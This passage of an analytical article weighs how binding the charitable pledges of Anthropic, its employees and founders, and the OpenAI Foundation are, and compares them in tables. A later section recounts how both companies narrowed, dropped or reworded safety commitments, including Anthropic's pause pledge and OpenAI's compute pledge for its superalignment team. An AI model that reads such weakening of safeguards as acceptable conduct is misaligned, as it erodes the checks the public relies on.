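The fund can also grow by 2 percent of the company for each 50 percent rise in the company's value, if the board agrees. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic will measure the rise from the $83 listing price, which would put the next step at $124.50. At that price, Anthropic would be worth about $2.25 trillion and the 2 percent about $45 billion. The other stockholders could easily afford this, since their shares would still be up about 47 percent after the dilution (1.5 × 0.98 = 1.47).

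Anthropic has not yet explained how it will count later steps, and the method greatly affects how much of the company the fund could hold. Suppose the share price rises tenfold, to $830. If each step adds half of the original $83, the price will have passed 18 steps, and the fund could hold 41 percent of the company. If each step is 50 percent above the one before, the price will have passed only five, and the fund could hold 15 percent.

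Under either reading the board can decline to add anything, so who chooses the directors matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before listing, gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the power to elect a majority of the board. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

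In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the same document that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. If he is right, the fund's growth depends mainly on seven people who have themselves promised to give away most of their stock, which is encouraging as long as they still intend to.

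### Employees' gifts and the company's match

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its equity donation program. For each share an employee donates, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if the employee is newer. A longer-serving employee who gives 10,000 shares, worth $830,000 at the listing price, directs a total of 40,000 shares to charity, worth $3.3 million.

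TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and Anthropic would match it with about $53 billion. Those figures imply that roughly two thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher matching rate.

The match is probably the most enforceable of Anthropic's promises. The company set out the terms in a written plan, which it filed with the prospectus, and employees have given up valuable shares relying on it. An employee whose gift went unmatched could argue that the company owed her the match under a contract, or at least that she had relied on its promise. She might also be more willing to complain than a charity hoping for another donation. But Anthropic may well be able to change the terms for future gifts.

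Pollard reports that Anthropic pays the match in non-voting Class N shares. The lack of votes should matter little to charities, because under the prospectus the shares can generally convert to ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unconnected buyer. The match uses no cash, but it dilutes the other stockholders. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, published by The Information, reported that the company had shown prospective investors a non-cash expense from its giving.

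An employee can't take back shares she has transferred to a donor-advised fund, but shares she has only pledged are less secure. Most holders face a 180-day lockup that runs to May 17, 2027 but could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. After that, donors decide how soon charities get the money. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, a company that runs donor-advised funds for Anthropic's staff, expects young AI workers to give faster than earlier donors did. He may be right, but his company benefits if they open accounts.

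Some charities are already spending money to prepare for the donations. GiveDirectly has raised investment to build up a supply of mobile phones, which poor households need to receive its cash transfers. If the donations never arrive, GiveDirectly will have no legal claim against anyone, because none of these donors has promised it anything. Its chief executive, Nick Allardice, describes his mood as "cautious optimism".

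### The founders' 80 percent

Anthropic's seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares between them. They have pledged to give away 80 percent, which comes to $112 billion at the listing price, or about $16 billion each. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and adds that the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

The founders control their own shares, and the pledge itself is revocable. They also face the longest lockup, which can last until November 18, 2027, but may end earlier, after the company reports its third-quarter results for that year. They can sell or give away a portion of their shares around the 180-day mark in May.

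The founders could have bound themselves before the listing. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic, put their whole stake into a nonprofit in 2025, according to a spokesperson whom Pollard cites. They may still influence how the nonprofit spends the money, but they can't take it back.

Keeping the pledge will be easier for Anthropic's founders than for many others. An ordinary founder who gives away 80 percent of her shares also gives away 80 percent of her votes, which alone may lead her to delay giving. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that an Anthropic founder keeps her full say over the special voting share as long as she holds at least 2 percent of the ordinary shares she had at the listing. After giving away 80 percent, she would still have stock worth about $4 billion.

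The seven founders also hold almost equal stakes. 张, in *Anthropic七位创始人近乎平分股权，IPO后持股价值或高达2000亿美元*, puts each holding at between 231 and 244 million shares. Since they made the same promise about nearly the same amount of money, outsiders will easily notice if one founder gives much less than the others, provided the gifts are public.

It is less clear what the 80 percent applies to. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the founders had pledged 80 percent of their "wealth". In the prospectus, filed in October, the pledge is 80 percent of their "personal equity in Anthropic". A pledge of wealth would also cover cash from past share sales and anything bought with it. Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, sold some shares in April 2026 for $25.91 each, and the prospectus lists all seven founders as selling stockholders. The earlier wording may have been loose, and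 shares are easier to count than wealth. But if the prospectus wording is the actual promise, it is somewhat narrower than the one Fortune reported.

The promise to give "80 percent of equity" also needs a date. Suppose a founder has 240 million shares at the listing, sells half over the next ten years to buy other investments, and then gives away 80 percent of the rest. She gives 96 million shares, 80 percent of what she has left but only 40 percent of what she started with. Stating the pledge as a number of shares would have removed the ambiguity.

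Like signers of the Giving Pledge, the founders may pay through private foundations or donor-advised funds. At least one may start soon. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that an Anthropic co-founder would donate within weeks to the government-backed Trump Accounts for children.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has given

OpenAI's main promise of money is different because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, already owns the shares. When OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025, the foundation said it would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning work to protect society from the risks of AI. It did not say when it would spend the money.

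On paper, the foundation can easily afford the $25 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), citing a tax filing obtained by The New York Times, reports that this made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation. The $25 billion is only about 15 percent of the total. The rest must serve the foundation's mission of making AI benefit humanity, but the foundation has not promised to spend any particular amount of it or to spend it by any date.

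In 2025 the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations. In the eight months before the December 2026 report, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars. The monthly rate of approvals was more than thirty times the monthly rate of giving in 2025, although this compares grants approved with grants made.

At $1 billion every eight months, the OpenAI Foundation would need almost 17 years to commit $25 billion. A private foundation with $167 billion would have to pay out about $8 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation has a fair excuse for now, since it took its present form only in late 2025 and nearly all its wealth is unlisted OpenAI stock. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, which would make it much easier for the foundation to raise cash and harder to excuse slow giving.

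Without a deadline, nobody can show that the foundation has broken its promise. Delaware's and California's attorneys general could act if its directors misused charitable assets, but they could hardly sue over a slow-growing grant program. The directors can also change their priorities within the foundation's mission, and most of them have sat on the company's board. Still, the shares belong to a charity, and OpenAI can't simply take them back. A beneficiary worried mainly that the donor will change its mind should prefer this arrangement to Anthropic's fund.

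### Smaller gifts and larger proposals

Both companies have also made pledges that don't depend on the share price. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to Claude Corps, a program that places people early in their careers at nonprofits. It promised at least 400 host organizations $10,000 each and free use of Claude. It also pledged $50 million through 2027 to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation for Bay Area nonprofits, and the first $500,000 has gone to a food bank, a homeless shelter and two other local causes.

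These three commitments total $400 million, less than 0.2 percent of the value of the stock that Anthropic and its people have promised, but they are easier to check. The San Francisco pledge has an amount, a recipient and an end date, so anyone can ask the foundation in 2028 whether the money came.

OpenAI's largest offer is a proposal that others would have to carry out. In April 2026 it suggested that the United States create a "Public Wealth Fund", which would hold a stake in the growth that AI produces across many companies and pay returns directly to the public. Sam Altman has discussed sharing the equity of AI companies with lawmakers from both parties. The proposal has a similar aim to Senator Sanders's plan, but OpenAI has not offered to hand over half its stock. It is reasonable for a company worried about its rivals to support a law that would bind every company, but this support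 costs OpenAI little unless Congress passes such a law.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and frequent critic of the AI companies, accused Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control". Nobody outside the company can rule that out yet. His complaint fits the fund fairly well but not the employee match, where Anthropic gives up the shares.

### What happened to their promises about safety

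Neither company has a long record of paying large sums, but both have made conditional promises about safety, some of which have already come due.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. It kept one such promise in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, so it applied the stricter protections its policy required at that level. About a week earlier, though, the company had made the requirement somewhat easier to meet by narrowing its security standard, so that it no longer had to guard against theft by some employees who already had access to the relevant systems.

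The promise to pause was far more expensive to keep, and Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. The company pointed to its competitors and said that governments had been slow to act and that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its new policy separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Mowshowitz finds the same division in the prospectus. As he reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will take the other steps to slow AI development only if its rivals do too.

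OpenAI made a promise that looks more like a pledge of money. In July 2023 it said that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team for this under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who also wrote the critique of the Windfall Clause. Both left in May 2024. Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute", and Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to giving it 20 percent.

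OpenAI broke up the team and said it would spread the work across its research groups. Altman later described the 20 percent as a commitment to safety work across the whole company. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to meet the broader version. But "safety work" can include much that a company would do anyway to make its products usable, and outsiders can't measure the computing power spent on it. OpenAI rewrote the promise before it was fully due, even if the company had always understood it in the broader sense.

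Unlike most conditional pledges, this one became easier to keep as OpenAI succeeded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by 2023, and OpenAI has since acquired many times as much. In the pledge's first year, however, chips were scarce, and OpenAI could not use the team's chips for products. A promise can evidently fail early because it competes with urgent needs, even if it would have been easy to keep a few years later.

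OpenAI has made two commitments that depend on its rivals' conduct in opposite ways. Its 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and help it. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would judge for itself whether either condition had been met.

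This record may carry over only partly to promises of money. The companies' main excuse for breaking safety promises was that keeping them would let competitors get ahead. Anthropic's founders can't use that excuse for their own shares, because giving them to a malaria charity wouldn't slow the company down. It would be a more plausible reason to limit the fund's later growth. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand, so its directors might argue that the company needs to save its stock for raising capital. OpenAI gave a similar reason for lifting its profit cap.

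### The promises compared

| Promise | Legal form | Trigger | Who controls the assets | Who could enforce it | Who can rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund, first 5% | Shares held by an LLC that Anthropic owns | None left; shares already contributed | Anthropic | Probably no outsider | Anthropic |
| Fund, later 2% steps | Company announcement | Each 50% rise in value, if the board agrees | Anthropic | Probably nobody | Anthropic's board |
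| Match of employees' gifts | Written plan | An employee's gift of shares | Anthropic, then the charity or donor-advised fund | Probably the employee, perhaps the recipient | Anthropic, probably only for future gifts |
| Founders' 80% | Revocable statement | No date; lockup ends by November 2027 | Each founder | Nobody | Each founder |
| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion | Announcement by a charity | None, and no deadline | The foundation | Attorneys general, but only against misuse | The foundation's directors |
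| Anthropic's pause | Company policy | Safety measures fall behind | Anthropic | Nobody | Anthropic, which dropped it in 2026 |
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Company announcement | July 2027 | OpenAI | Nobody | OpenAI, which broadened it |

At Anthropic, the larger promises have weaker legal forms. The founders' $112 billion is backed only by their word. The fund's $70 billion is at least in a separate entity, but the company owns that entity. The match would be worth about $46 billion at the listing price, and it has written terms and people with a reason to insist on them.

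### How much the founders might give

There is no earlier record of seven people becoming this rich at once after all promising to give away 80 percent. Applying the rates from other promises to the founders' pledge can still show how much reasonable guesses might differ. The table uses the listing price, at which the founders' whole stake was worth $140 billion and the pledged part $112 billion.

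| Past record | Rate | Founders' gifts at that rate | Why it may not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living Giving Pledge signers from 2010 who were still billionaires | Gave 17.8% of their wealth in 15 years | $25 billion | They can still give by will, and the count left out people who gave enough to stop being billionaires |
| Copenhagen residents who promised to donate later | At most 40% paid | $45 billion or less | The sums were small and some people probably forgot |
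| Giving Pledge signers who had died | Gave 43% of their wealth on average | $60 billion | They had promised only half, and the study's formula has errors |
| Founders Pledge members with exits by 2017 | 56% of the money expected was on its way to charity | $63 billion | There were only 29 exits, some buyers had not yet paid, and members had signed a contract |
| Companies with cage-free egg promises | 92% kept | $103 billion | Companies made these promises, at low cost, and campaigners checked them every year |

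The estimates range from $25 billion to $103 billion, and even that range understates the uncertainty. The signers who died had promised at least 50 percent of their wealth and gave 43 percent, or 86 percent of the minimum. Anthropic's founders would give $60 billion if they gave the same share of their wealth as those signers did, and $96 billion if they gave the same share of what they promised. The record can't show which pattern people follow, because everyone in it promised roughly the same share of their wealth.

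The two middle estimates, $60 billion and $63 billion, are close only by chance, so they don't support each other. One is based on a lifetime of giving and the other on a snapshot of payments still in progress.

Several things about Anthropic's founders favor a result above the middle of the range. They keep their voting power, they would remain billionaires, and they promised in public alongside six colleagues with the same obligation. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that the sense of "extreme peril" around AI should make these donors feel more urgency than earlier ones, though he also thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But the founders promised far more than half, set no date and can withdraw. A charity planning its budget for 2028 should assume much less than even the lowest figure, since the equivalent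 group of signers took 15 years to give $25 billion.

Every amount in the table also depends on the share price. The pledge was worth $118 billion at $87.64 a share and would be worth $54 billion at $40. At the lower price, a founder who gave every promised share would have honored the pledge in full while giving less than half of the headline figure.

Outsiders will be able to follow some of the gifts. American securities rules require directors and executive officers of listed companies to report gifts of stock within two business days. According to 张, Anthropic counts only Dario and Daniela Amodei as executive officers, so the other five founders may not have to report their gifts as quickly, or at all.
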